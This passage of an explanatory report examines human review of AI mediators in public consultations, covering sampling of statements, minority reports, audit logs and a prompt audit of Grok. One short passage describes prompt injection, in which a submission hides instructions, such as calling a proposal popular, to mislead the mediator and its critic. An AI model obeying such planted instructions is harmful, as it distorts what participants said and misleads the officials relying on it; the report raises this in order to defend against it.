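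The two tests used different responses, so deference may not explain the whole gap. But one consultation, on national transport strategy, allows a closer comparison. For three of its questions, researchers wrote their own lists of themes, and about 60% of the AI's themes matched theirs. For 19 questions, reviewers started with the AI's list and left 89% of its themes essentially unchanged.

Part of this difference may come from the method, because an AI judged the matches in the blind test and the researchers may have left minor themes off their lists. Still, people who see a plausible list first probably accept themes they wouldn't have written themselves, a risk the department acknowledges.

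The *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a larger study by the Incubator for AI, a British government team, has a related problem. It covers the Consult tool and a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Reviewers left the AI's labels unchanged for 73% of responses, while pairs of reviewers gave identical labels for 65%. The Incubator concludes that the AI agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with one another.

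However, all the reviewers started from the AI's labels, so a reviewer disagreed with the AI only by changing a label, while two reviewers could disagree if either changed one. If each reviewer independently changed the labels on 27% of responses, and no two made the same change, each would agree with the AI on 73% of responses but with another reviewer on only 53%. This gap would appear however good or bad the AI's labels were.

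The reviewers added 19,047 labels, removed 6,498 and spent longer on long responses, so they were not simply approving everything. The median check took 19 seconds. They marked 4.5% of responses as raising a theme missing from the list, which the Incubator takes as a sign that the list omitted nothing common. The list could still omit an issue such as young carers, which only 3% of residents (nine of 300) raised.

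Reviewers sometimes have too little time to read every response. Think Digital Partners' *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) describes a review of the water industry in which Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If that is their combined time, they had less than two seconds per response. Checking a sample is reasonable, but the convenor should publish its size.

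These evaluations cover the sorting of responses, not the drafting of joint statements, and agreement rates can't show how many errors reviewers missed. A convenor can estimate how many they miss by planting a few altered statements among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. The convenor should tell reviewers in advance that some statements have been altered, and must remove those statements afterwards. To reduce deference to the AI, reviewers should read some submissions and write down the main proposals before they see its draft.

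### What current guidance asks for

Guidance on AI in public consultations generally recommends human review but gives few details. People Powered's *Using AI after a participatory process finishes* recommends more review for sensitive or local consultations, in case the model misses whole sections of the discussion. It also notes that many platforms show AI summaries only to administrators, so participants can't correct them.

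The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), produced with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, examines 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. Its chapter *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* classes 32 of them as pilots or one-off projects. It warns that officials may accept AI output because it seems neutral, and that AI-written consensus statements may reduce a complex debate to "central options".

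The study's recommendations, in *What can governments do?*, include training officials to question AI output and giving citizens a way to seek redress, but they leave governments to decide who should check a draft and how much of the source material they should read. Digital Watch's *New blueprint ensures fair AI in democratic processes* reports that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law wants meaningful human oversight at every stage.

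Some guides omit human review. Google's seven-step guide to large public conversations, for example, goes straight from analysing the data with AI to sharing the report and acting on it. The Department for Transport requires reviewers to check the list of themes against a random sample of responses, but checking the labels on individual responses is optional.

### Reading 30 statements out of 200

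Suppose 1,000 residents discuss the voting age in 200 groups of five, and the AI mediator writes a statement for each group. Ten of the statements distort what their groups wrote. A facilitator picks 30 of the 200 statements at random and compares each with the five opinions it was based on.

The chance that a particular distorted statement falls outside the sample is 170/200. If it does, the chance for the next one is 169/199, and so on. The chance of missing all ten is therefore

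170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191 ≈ 0.19.

So even a facilitator who recognises every distortion they read has a 19% chance of finding nothing wrong. The table also shows the chance for a facilitator who recognises only half of the distortions they read. It is based on four minutes per statement, enough to read about 450 words and compare the texts.

| Statements read | Chance of finding none, if the facilitator recognises all distortions | If the facilitator recognises half | Distorted statements in the sample, on average | Hours |
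|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19% | 45% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 60 | 3% | 19% | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 5 | 7 |
| 200 | 0% | 0.1% | 10 | 13 |

Reading 51 statements would bring the first figure below 5%. But a random sample is better for finding a problem than for fixing it, since even a facilitator who catches every distortion in the 60 statements they read leaves about seven in the others. The convenor should commit in advance to having someone read all the remaining statements if the sample turns up even one serious distortion.

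A targeted sample can find more distorted statements in the same time. Suppose software flags 40 statements as risky, and eight of the ten distorted ones are among them. If the facilitator reads 20 flagged statements and ten unflagged ones, the sample will contain four distorted statements on average, and the chance of missing all ten falls to about 0.1%. If the flags are random, the chance is 19%, as before. If all ten distorted statements are unflagged, the chance rises to 51%, and it would be 100% if the facilitator read only flagged statements.

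The Department for Transport suggests running the analysis several times and sending people the cases where the runs disagree. The software shouldn't rely on the model's stated confidence to choose what to flag, because the department found that its model appeared almost certain of every label it tested, including ones that reviewers considered wrong.

To find missing options, reviewers need to read a sample of the responses instead of the AI-written statements. If 5,000 responses contain 15 main themes, each in at least 5% of responses, reviewers should read 120 to be 95% confident of seeing every theme, according to the department's calculator. At the average speed of the department's reviewers, this takes just over three hours. But a sample of 120 has about a 30% chance of missing a theme that appears in only 1% of responses.

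### Checking in layers

The residents who wrote the opinions can often find more distortions than a facilitator who checks a sample. Suppose each of the ten distorted statements misrepresents one person, and half of the residents reply when asked whether their group's statement is accurate. They would find five of the ten on average, and each would spend only a minute or two.

Human review is the main appeal of the layered process that Tessler and colleagues propose for 1,000 people, which combines the statements of 100 tables of ten in stages. Each table first checks its own statement. A delegate from each table could then check the statement for its cluster of ten tables, and a delegate from each cluster could check the final statement.

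If opinions and statements are as long as those in the Habermas Machine experiments, nobody has to read more than about 1,400 words at any stage, whereas one person reviewing everything would have to read 65,000. Tessler and colleagues cite earlier work that divided books in a similar way for a model that could process only about 1,500 words at a time.

However, an idea can disappear even if every layer is accurate. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 residents mention young carers, and each table's statement includes only points that at least three of its members made. If the convenor assigns residents to tables at random, there is about a three-in-four chance that no table's statement mentions young carers. Anyone who checked a later statement against the ones it was based on would still find it accurate.

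To prevent this, each table should pass on a list of the points it left out, with the number of people who made each one. The mediator can add up the numbers, so the final delegates would see that 30 people had raised the issue. Somebody has to check that the mediator hasn't counted different points as one, but that is easier than searching 1,000 opinions.

### AI critics as aids to the reviewer

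A critic can speed up review by linking each sentence in a draft to the submissions that support it and marking sentences without support. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries.

Reviewers may defer to the critic instead of the mediator and treat unmarked sentences as correct, so they should make their own notes before opening the critic's list. Planting errors in the text can test whether this works. If reviewers catch most of the errors that the critic flags but few of the others, they are relying on the critic too heavily.

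Links to people's original words are more useful than the AI's explanations. Users of the Department for Transport's tool liked being able to trace a final theme back to earlier versions. The tool also gives a reason for creating or merging each theme, but an AI writes these reasons and can give a convincing one for a bad merger.

Human reviewers can also help catch attempts to manipulate the AI. A submission could contain hidden instructions, such as to describe a proposal as popular, which might mislead both the mediator and the critic. A person who reads the submission would probably notice them at once. The department is testing its tool against such attacks.

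### When the reviewer has views too

The main objection to human review is that it moves discretion from the machine to a person who may care about the result. This is a problem, especially when the reviewers work for the convenor. At the Department for Transport, the reviewers include policy officials, who may remove themes they consider unimportant from a policy perspective. Reviewers removed some themes as irrelevant or too specific, and a council official could give the same reasons for leaving out young carers.

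Requiring a reason for every edit helps a little, and the department's reviewers already have to justify each theme on the final list with a comment. But a reason such as "too specific" is easy to write and hard to disprove, so the convenor should accept an edit only if the reviewer names a fault from the checklist and points to the submissions that show it. The convenor should also log the original wording with the edit. A reviewer who thinks an issue is too rare for the main list could move it to a separate one. The department's tool keeps such a list. In a consultation on driving tests, it averaged 64 rare themes per question, alongside 16 main themes.

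Two reviewers from opposed sides provide a stronger check. Either may report a fault, but a change takes effect only if both agree. If each independently recognises half of the distortions, together they will find three-quarters. They may also disagree often. The Incubator's pairs of reviewers, who weren't chosen for opposing views, differed on 35% of responses. At that rate, reviewers of 200 statements would have 70 disputes to settle.

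When the two reviewers can't agree on a statement, the people who gave the opinions should decide whether it represents them. Review by two people is weakest when both dislike the same idea. A supporter and an opponent of lowering the voting age might both want to drop a proposed trial in local elections, since it is neither's first choice. A third reviewer who favours a compromise would help, as would a right of appeal.

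Any participant who thinks a draft misstates or omits their view should be able to appeal. A panel of perhaps five residents, chosen by lot, should decide the appeal, and nobody who edited the draft should sit on the panel. The panel can compare the draft with the participant's submission in a few minutes.

An appeal should correct misstatements of people's views in the draft without giving those views extra weight. A panel that hears only from dissatisfied people could overcorrect, as the Habermas Machine did after critiques, so the panel should see how many submissions support each position. Appeals also depend on people reading the draft, so the convenor should send it to every participant alongside their own submission.

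### Hours and delay

For the consultation with 300 residents, a full review might take about 30 hours of people's time.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers read all 300 submissions and check the draft | 16 |
| The reviewers settle disagreements and write reasons | 4 |
| Five residents spend two hours on appeals | 10 |

The first figure uses the Department for Transport's average of 160 minutes per 100 responses, though individual reviewers took from 45 minutes to five hours. The review would add about a week to the process, with two days for reading, three for participants to appeal and one or two for decisions and corrections.

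Human review takes longer than the seconds an AI system needs to write a draft, but it is much faster than analysing everything by hand. According to the OECD study's chapter *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a British consultation with 30,000 responses typically takes 25 analysts three months. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, even with human review of the themes.

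A convenor with less time can read a sample of the submissions and of any intermediate statements. People should still check every option on the final ballot, because there are only a few and an error there directly affects the vote.

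## Recording dissent and minority reports

A joint statement can pass every accuracy check and still omit how many people disagree with it. If 34 of 40 residents accept a trial of voting at 16 and six reject it, a council that reads only "residents would accept a trial" never learns what the six objected to. A convenor can prevent this by guaranteeing dissenters a minority report, in which they state their position and reasons, and publishing it with the main result.

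### How well AI represents minority views

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people rated a set of summaries. The researchers used these ratings to train a scoring model that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents one person's opinion.

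They then gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and compared minorities' scores with everyone else's, using two definitions of a minority.

| Who counts as a minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on how AI changes people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who think most Americans disagree with them | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| People whose opinions software finds unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

These gaps look small, but even the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only about 0.07 in average score, which also covers qualities such as neutrality. When the researchers picked groups at random instead, these gaps almost disappeared (0.001 to 0.002).

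Of the people who felt outnumbered or held rare views, fewer than a tenth did both. People who felt outnumbered often held common views or were unsure, such as one who wanted more data before judging tariffs. People with rare views usually didn't know their views were rare. One thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha. A convenor who waits for minorities to come forward will therefore miss many unusual ideas, but relying on software instead will miss many people who feel ignored.

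The gaps are approximate because the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately (0.48) with those of individual human raters. The best general-purpose model the researchers tried reached only about 0.20.

The Habermas Machine represented minority views better, at least on average. In the test that Tessler and colleagues describe, only its revised statements weighted views disproportionately, and they favored minorities, perhaps because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. Mediating among five opinions is also easier than mediating among 1,000.

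Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, explain how that test worked. The researchers who ran it defined the minority as the people on the less common side of an initial agree-or-disagree question. They turned each opinion and the winning statement into text embeddings, then estimated how much each opinion contributed to the statement. Chooi and colleagues object that fairness on average guarantees nothing to the minority in any particular group.

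A statement can also move towards a minority's view without recording that anyone still disagrees. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes a related criticism of the Habermas Machine, that high ratings can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the system found wording everybody could tolerate. A minority report lets people who merely tolerated the wording explain their reservations.

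### Simulated groups agree too much

A convenor might try to predict dissent by having language models play the residents. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested this with a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Each AI agent started from the answer one real participant gave before the group's discussion.

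In 51% of the 45 human groups where everybody spoke, every member ended up giving the same answer. The same happened in 85% of the matching AI groups in the model's chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. When Shao relabelled the cards so that the model couldn't recognise the puzzle, groups in reasoning mode still agreed almost every time, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

These results come from one puzzle with a correct answer, and most come from one model. Shao also mentions the opposite pattern on a subjective task, so a simulated debate about the voting age might show too much agreement or too little, and a convenor should ask the residents in either case.

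Measured agreement can depend on how silent members are counted. In the 100 human groups, about a fifth of participants never posted a message. The share of groups that reached full agreement was 24% if silent members kept their last recorded answer, and 57% if only those who posted counted. Similarly, if 24 of 40 residents accept a statement, eight reject it and eight don't vote, support is 60% of all residents or 75% of those who voted. The convenor should therefore publish how many accepted, rejected and didn't vote.

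### Letting a minority block the worst drafts

A voting rule can protect a minority before a minority report is needed. Chooi and colleagues point out that the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, readily lets a slight majority override everyone else. They imagine a model that writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if slightly more than half of the voters prefer it.

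One proposed standard is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. A group that makes up 30% of voters can block a draft if all its members prefer the same set of other drafts to it, and that set contains more than 70% of all the drafts. The larger the group, the smaller that set needs to be.

With 40 residents and 16 drafts, the numbers are as follows.

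| Residents who object | Drafts they must all prefer | Drafts they can block, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 7 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | None |

Two residents can't block any draft, because there are only 15 others. At least one draft always survives, so the rule can't cause a deadlock. In tests using preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of this standard.

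Whether a minority can use the veto depends on which drafts are in the batch. If 14 of the 16 drafts are versions of what the majority wants, the minority has too few alternatives to block any of those 14. Chooi and colleagues therefore want the drafts to come from a source that voters broadly accept. A convenor can't assume that voters will accept a model as the source when models have a slant. Blocking a draft also leaves no record of why people disliked it.

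### Oregon's minority statements

Oregon has a well-documented system for publishing dissent. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of around 20 randomly chosen voters studies a state ballot measure, then writes a page for the official voters' pamphlet. Under Oregon Revised Statutes 250.139, the panel meets for three to five days and gives supporters and opponents equal time unless most panelists decide otherwise.

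Oregon's *ORS 250.141* lets the panel file one statement for the measure and one against, each of up to 250 words. If the panel is unanimous, it can print "No panelist took this position" in place of the missing statement. Representatives of each campaign may comment on a draft, but the panelists decide whether to change it.

The Citizens' Initiative Review's *CIR Statements 2010 2018* (2021) show how large the minorities were in seven statewide reviews.

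| Measure | Year | Minority | Share of panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73, longer mandatory sentences | 2010 | 3 of 24 | 12.5% |
| 85, corporate tax refunds for schools | 2012 | 5 of 24 | 21% |
| 90, open primaries | 2014 | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| 82, private casinos | 2012 | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| 92, labels on genetically engineered food | 2014 | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| 97, higher corporate taxes | 2016 | 9 of 20 | 45% |
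| 74, medical marijuana dispensaries | 2010 | 11 of 24 | 46% |

The three panelists who supported Measure 73 got their own statement, with six reasons and a summary. The panel also printed how many members agreed with each factual finding. All 24 accepted the description of the existing sentencing law, but only 21 accepted that mandatory sentences hadn't proved to be a significant deterrent. Voters could see that the panel agreed on what the law already said but disagreed about whether such sentences deter crime.

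Some reviews outside Oregon stopped reporting how many panelists took each side. In Massachusetts in 2016, the whole panel chose what it considered the strongest reasons on each side. This gives voters two carefully made arguments, and no panelist has to reveal a minority position. But readers can't tell a 21–3 split from an 11–9 one. In Phoenix in 2014, a supermajority of the panel approved the statements on both sides, which could let a majority keep out an argument it disliked.

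A convenor who uses an AI mediator can adopt most of Oregon's rules unchanged. The default line for unanimous panels is especially useful, because without it, readers who find no minority report can't tell whether everyone agreed or nobody was invited to dissent. The convenor could print "All 40 residents were invited to write a minority report, and none did."

### Five statements for 100 people

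A mediator can produce several statements that each represent an equal share of the group, instead of one joint statement with a minority report attached. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a process which guarantees that these statements represent large minorities.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement stands for 20 people. The process works like this.

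1. The language model looks for a statement that some 20 people would all rate highly. It tries to make the lowest of their 20 ratings as high as possible.
2. The process adds that statement to the list and sets aside the 20 people who like it most.
3. It repeats this with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

Suppose 45 of 100 residents want a voting age of 16 for all elections, 20 want a trial in local elections, 20 want to keep the age at 18, and 15 care only about better civics lessons. The five statements could come out as follows.

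| Statement | Residents it represents |
|---|---|
| Lower the voting age for all elections | 20 |
| Lower it for all elections, and register pupils at school | 20 |
| Try it in local elections first | 20 |
| Keep the voting age at 18 | 20 |
| Improve civics lessons, whatever the voting age | 15 who want this most, and 5 who want a lower voting age |

A single consensus statement might never have mentioned keeping the age at 18. Here the 20 opponents are entitled to a statement, as long as they would all rate the same one highly. If half of them want to keep the age at 18 and the others want to raise it to 21, there may be no statement that they would all rate highly.

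Fish and colleagues' formal guarantee, *balanced justified representation*, concerns how people are matched to statements, with 20 people per statement. It rules out any group of 20 or more people who all rate the statements they were matched to below a certain level but would all rate some other statement at or above it. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because if even one member of a group of 20 is matched to a statement they rate at that level, the other 19 are too few to be covered.

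The proof also assumes that the model predicts people's ratings perfectly. In tests on a seven-point scale, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points.

The researchers tried the process on abortion policy. They drew five statements from the views of 100 Americans and asked 100 others to rate them. They then matched 20 people to each statement, choosing the matches that gave the highest average rating, which makes the result look better. Of the 100 raters, 84 thought their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". A list that GPT-4o wrote from the same opinions in a single step scored 78, so the longer process brought a modest gain.

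To look for people the process had ignored, the researchers compared the two lists. The largest group with a complaint was five people who would have given top marks to a statement for criminalising abortion in all cases. The guarantee did not cover them because it required a group of 20, but a minority report with a low threshold would have. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants also vote on one another's own statements as well as the model's, and that the convenor adopt the list only if these votes reveal no ignored group of 20.

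Several statements are useful to a council that wants to know the range of opinion before it decides. They are less useful to a group that has to recommend one course of action, because the council would receive five statements and have to choose among them itself.

### How many people should be able to trigger a report

In Fish and colleagues' process, the number of statements sets the threshold, so with five statements a group needs 20% of the people to get one. A minority report needs an explicit threshold. The table compares three thresholds for 40 residents, assuming that at least 21 support the main statement and nobody signs more than one report.

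| Trigger | Signatures needed | Most reports possible | Chance of a report if 10% of the town holds the view | Chance if 20% does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 9 | 92% | Over 99% |
| 15% | 6 | 3 | 21% | 84% |
| 25% | 10 | 1 | 1% | 27% |

The last two columns assume that the convenor draws the 40 residents at random and that everyone who holds the view signs. In practice some won't sign, so the real chances are lower.

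A 5% trigger protects almost every view of any size, but nine reports of 250 words would overshadow a main statement half that length. A 25% trigger would deny a report to two groups of nine who object for opposite reasons, even though together they make up nearly half of the residents. It would also have excluded the five Oregonians who opposed Measure 85 and the three who supported Measure 73, while the 15% trigger would have excluded only the three.

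For a group of this size, 15% seems the best threshold for a full minority report. An objection shared by two or more residents but below that threshold could still get one sentence in a list of other objections, with the number of residents who hold it. This would record the smallest groups' views without making the document much longer. Neither rule would help the nine young carers in the consultation with 300 residents, because they are only 3% of the group. They need the separate right to restore a dropped issue.

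Dissenters also need to find others who share their objection. After the vote, the convenor can ask each opponent for a reason, have the mediator group similar reasons, and invite each group to write together. Some residents may oppose a trial of voting at 16 in local elections because they think that is too young, and others because they want the change immediately, so they shouldn't have to sign the same text. The convenor should also contact people whose opinions the software marks as unusual, since they may not realise that the main statement has left them out.

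### Who should write it

The mediator could easily write the minority report as well as the main statement, but an experiment on AI support for dissenters suggests that people may not welcome this. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in South Korea into groups of four, with three playing senior employees and one a junior. The groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bold one. The juniors also believed that the seniors' evaluations would affect their pay.

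Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, an AI posted counterarguments to the majority view every eight messages. In the other half, the AI did the same, and the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this.

| Change in juniors' ratings, on a seven-point scale | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and reworded messages |
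|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the decision | +1.17 | −0.63 |
| Feeling safe to disagree | −0.01 | −1.40 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made its own arguments against the majority. When it also restated their messages, they felt less safe than without any AI, contrary to what the researchers expected. In interviews, some juniors said they had hoped the AI would make their views count for more, then watched the seniors dismiss them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Other juniors disliked the rewording or felt the ideas were no longer theirs.

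The study had only 24 juniors, 12 in each version, and they were playing a role. Waiting for the AI's next turn may also have annoyed them. Neither version gave them much power, since the group's decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. But the results support using AI to raise objections before a vote and letting dissenters speak for themselves afterwards.

The people who sign a minority report should write it. They can ask the mediator for a first draft, a translation or a list of supporting submissions, but nothing should appear under their name until they approve the wording. Supporters of the main statement may point out factual errors, as the campaigns do in Oregon, but may not edit the report. Three days should be enough for a text of this length.

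### Where the report appears

The convenor should print a minority report on the same page as the main statement, in the same type, and give it the same word limit. A link at the bottom of the page does little for the people who wrote the report. If the mediator also writes a shorter version of the statement for the press, that version should mention the minority report and how many people signed it.

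Giving both texts equal space can make a small minority look like half of the group. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) describes a list with one statement for a proposal and one against, and calls it highly misleading when the two opinions aren't equally common. It recommends dividing the space in proportion to the number of people who hold each view.

Allocating space in proportion to each group's size works for a long list of statements but not for a single report. In a 500-word report, a group with 15% of the residents would get 75 words, barely enough to state a position, let alone give reasons. It works better to give each position equal space and put the number of supporters above each text. Oregon's page on Measure 73 did this, with "21 of 24" above one statement and "3 of 24" above the other.

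### A weaker mandate

The main drawback of recording dissent is that it somewhat weakens the result. A council under pressure from developers or unions can more easily ignore a recommendation if six participants have signed a dissent. But if the convenor publishes only the agreement, the six may complain to a newspaper, and the council will then learn that the consensus it relied on was incomplete.

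Recording disagreement might help people accept decisions they disagree with. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, ran an experiment with 181 people on questions such as raising the minimum wage. All of them saw decisions go against their stated preferences. Some had first explored a chart of other participants' predicted positions and listened to recordings of their experiences. This group considered the decisions more legitimate than the others did, and thought better of people who disagreed with them.

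The experiment didn't test minority reports, and no real policy depended on the result. Seeing the range of views made some people more aware of their divisions and didn't consistently make them more willing to talk to the other side. A minority report that includes a few personal reasons as well as arguments might have some of the same benefit, but nobody has shown this.

### Tactical reports

People who are sure of getting their own report have less reason to compromise on the main statement. They can also threaten to write one unless the group changes the text. Such a threat from six residents may produce a better draft, but it can also turn the final round into bargaining. A 15% threshold for minority reports limits how many groups can make this threat.

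Opponents might also split up to fill more space. If 22 residents support the statement and 18 oppose it, the 18 can submit three reports with six signatures each, so that readers see three dissenting texts and only one in favor. Printing the number of signatures makes this less attractive, because one report signed by 18 people looks much stronger than three signed by six each. Supporters of the main statement could also sign a deliberately weak minority report, so the software should accept signatures only from people who voted against the statement.

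### Protecting the people who disagree

A minority report can expose the people it is meant to protect. A tenant who objects to a housing plan may not want a landlord on the council to know. Removing names often isn't enough. Lee and colleagues note that anonymous feedback tends to fail in small groups because an unusual opinion reveals its author. In a group of six, a 15% trigger would let one person write a report, and the other five would probably guess who it was.

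The convenor can set a minimum of five signatures for a minority report, as well as a percentage. Smaller groups can pool their objections with others who discussed the same question, so that a report comes from seven people across 20 tables instead of one person at one table. The convenor should publish only overall totals. If it publishes results by table, an 8–0 vote shows how everyone at that table voted, and a breakdown by age could show how the only two teenagers in the room voted.

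Having an AI reword the report would hide a recognisable writing style, but it risks the loss of ownership that juniors described in the experiment. The signatories should see both versions before deciding whether the protection is worth that risk. They should also be able to withdraw until the convenor publishes the report, even if this takes the group below the threshold. If it does, the convenor can still print the objection as a single sentence, provided the remaining signatories agree.

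## Publishing prompts, model versions and logs

A minority report shows who disagreed with a joint statement and why, but not how the mediator arrived at that statement or whether somebody steered the mediator towards it. To check that, an outsider needs an audit log, which is a record of the inputs, prompts, model version, drafts, selections and edits.

### What belongs in the log

| Item | What to record | What it can expose |
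|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Every prompt in full, with any background documents | A line that favours one side |
| Model and settings | Exact version, randomness setting, number of drafts, voting rule | A switch to a different model after the convenor tested the first |
| Inputs | Every submission as the mediator received it | Submissions that somebody dropped, altered or invented |
| Drafts | All of them, including those nobody saw | Repeated runs until a convenient draft appeared |
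| Scores and selections | Predicted rankings, the winner, participants' real votes | A chosen draft that didn't win |
| Human edits | The text before and after, who changed it and why | A change of substance presented as a correction |
| Times | When each step happened | Rules that changed after the opinions arrived |

An incomplete log can be worse than no log. Suppose the council would rather not hold a trial of voting at 16, and the six residents submit their opinions at 14:00. At 14:05 the mediator writes 16 drafts, and the winning draft proposes a trial. At 14:12 the operator adds "Avoid temporary measures" to the prompt and runs the mediator again. The new winning draft mentions only civics lessons, and the residents receive that one.

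The council can truthfully announce that this draft beat 15 others. A log that starts at 14:12 would reveal no problem, but a complete log would show that there were two batches and that the operator added the line after reading the opinions.

Outsiders can also use the log to check the selection. They can rerun the Schulze method on the predicted rankings to confirm that the right draft won, or try another voting rule to see whether the result depended on it. They can also compare the predictions with the rankings residents later gave. This would show whether the mediator predicted one side's preferences less accurately, for example if it was right 80% of the time for supporters of a lower voting age but 60% for opponents.

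When a mediator runs on a commercial chatbot, the vendor may put its own instructions ahead of the convenor's, and the convenor may not have access to them. The convenor should ask the vendor for these instructions and state in the log if the vendor refuses.

### The "Explain this post" audit

The social network X has a feature called "Explain this post", which uses the language model Grok to add context to posts. X publishes the feature's prompt. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who also ran the experiment on AI-edited posts, used that prompt to test whether the explanations lean to one side on abortion.

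The researchers took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from a 2016 collection, each from a different account. They put each post's address into the prompt for a version of Grok 4.1 with web search switched on. Every answer contained three one-sentence claims. Because Grok's answers vary, they asked about each post five times, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, then labelled each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

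For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval: 9 to 38) and 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice post than a pro-life one (1 to 8).

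The posts themselves could explain some of this, for example if the pro-life posts contained more factual claims for Grok to support. The next step controlled for this by keeping the posts the same and changing the prompt.

X's prompt gives Grok four guidelines for a good answer. The researchers repeated the procedure with each guideline removed in turn. The third guideline reads, "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular views.) Adding this line to the other three produced many more pro-life claims and fewer pro-choice and neutral ones. It widened the gap in support by about 20 points (11 to 28) and the gap in contradiction by about 5 (2 to 8). Without it, neither gap was statistically significant.

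Reading the prompt would not have been enough to discover this. A careful reader might have suspected the third guideline, but could hardly have known which side it would favour on abortion, or by how much. The other guidelines had effects too. The first, which asks for relevant context, made Grok's claims more neutral, while the fourth, which asks for scientific evidence, made them less neutral.

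A convenor can test a mediator's prompt in the same way. A ten-line prompt requires 11 versions, one complete and ten that each omit a different line. Generating 16 drafts per version from each of two mirrored sets of opinions produces 352 drafts. Using the earlier figures for random variation, the difference in slant between two versions has a standard error of about 0.025, so a line that shifts the slant by 0.05 would be only just detectable. With ten comparisons, there is also up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The convenor should therefore retest any line that appears to shift the slant, using more drafts, before concluding that it does.

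### What the audit couldn't establish

The most important gap is that nobody outside X can confirm that the live feature used the published prompt. The researchers copied the feature as closely as they could, but they ran their copy through the developer service of xAI, Grok's maker. The live feature could have used a newer prompt, a different model or extra instructions.

Such differences can also arise by accident, as with the bug that made Polis ignore its published formula.

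The audit also measured which side a claim helped, not whether the claim was true. It covered one topic, using posts about ten years old. The researchers ran five of the 16 possible combinations of the four guidelines, so they can't rule out that the third guideline has this effect only alongside one of the others. An AI labelled the claims after seeing five examples of each kind. The researchers printed the labelling prompt too, so readers can see that one of the five anti-abortion examples appears twice. This probably made little difference, but readers couldn't have noticed it if the researchers had only described their method.

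### Committing to a prompt before the session

A convenor can publish a digital fingerprint of the prompt before reading the opinions, to prove that it didn't change the prompt afterwards. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common program, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

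1. Before anyone submits an opinion, the convenor puts the prompts, model version, settings, number of drafts and voting rule into one file. It adds a long random number.
2. It calculates the file's fingerprint and emails it to every participant.
3. After the session, it publishes the file.
4. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint again and check that it matches.

Without the random number, residents who knew the council was choosing between two prompts could calculate both fingerprints and see which one matched. Emailing a single fingerprint to everybody stops the convenor from preparing five files and later revealing whichever suits it.

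Publishing the prompt itself in advance is simpler than publishing a fingerprint of it, and lets residents object to it. A fingerprint is useful when publishing the prompt early would help people manipulate the mediator.

Submissions can have fingerprints too. Each resident gets their submission's fingerprint as a receipt, again with a random number, and the convenor later publishes the full list of fingerprints. A resident whose receipt is not on the list knows that the convenor lost or removed the submission. To catch invented submissions, someone also has to check the list against the register of participants.

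A matching fingerprint shows that the file existed before the session, but not that the mediator used it. Ideally, someone other than the operator would load the file and start the run. If that isn't possible, an auditor can enter test opinions through the live website and compare the drafts it produces with those from the published file.

### Rerunning drafts

An outsider who reruns a logged prompt will rarely get the same text. Fixing the starting value of the model's random numbers helps, but the output of many hosted models still varies a little. The outsider therefore has to rerun the prompt many times and check how unusual the official draft is compared with the results.

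Suppose the official draft leaves out the trial in local elections, and so do five of 50 reruns. Without manipulation, the mediator would omit the trial about one time in ten, so this omission isn't evidence of manipulation. If none of the 50 reruns had left it out, the true omission rate would probably be below 6%, and the omission from the official draft would need explaining.

Patterns across groups are more informative. If ten groups submit similar opinions, the chance that at least four of their statements omit the trial is about 1%.

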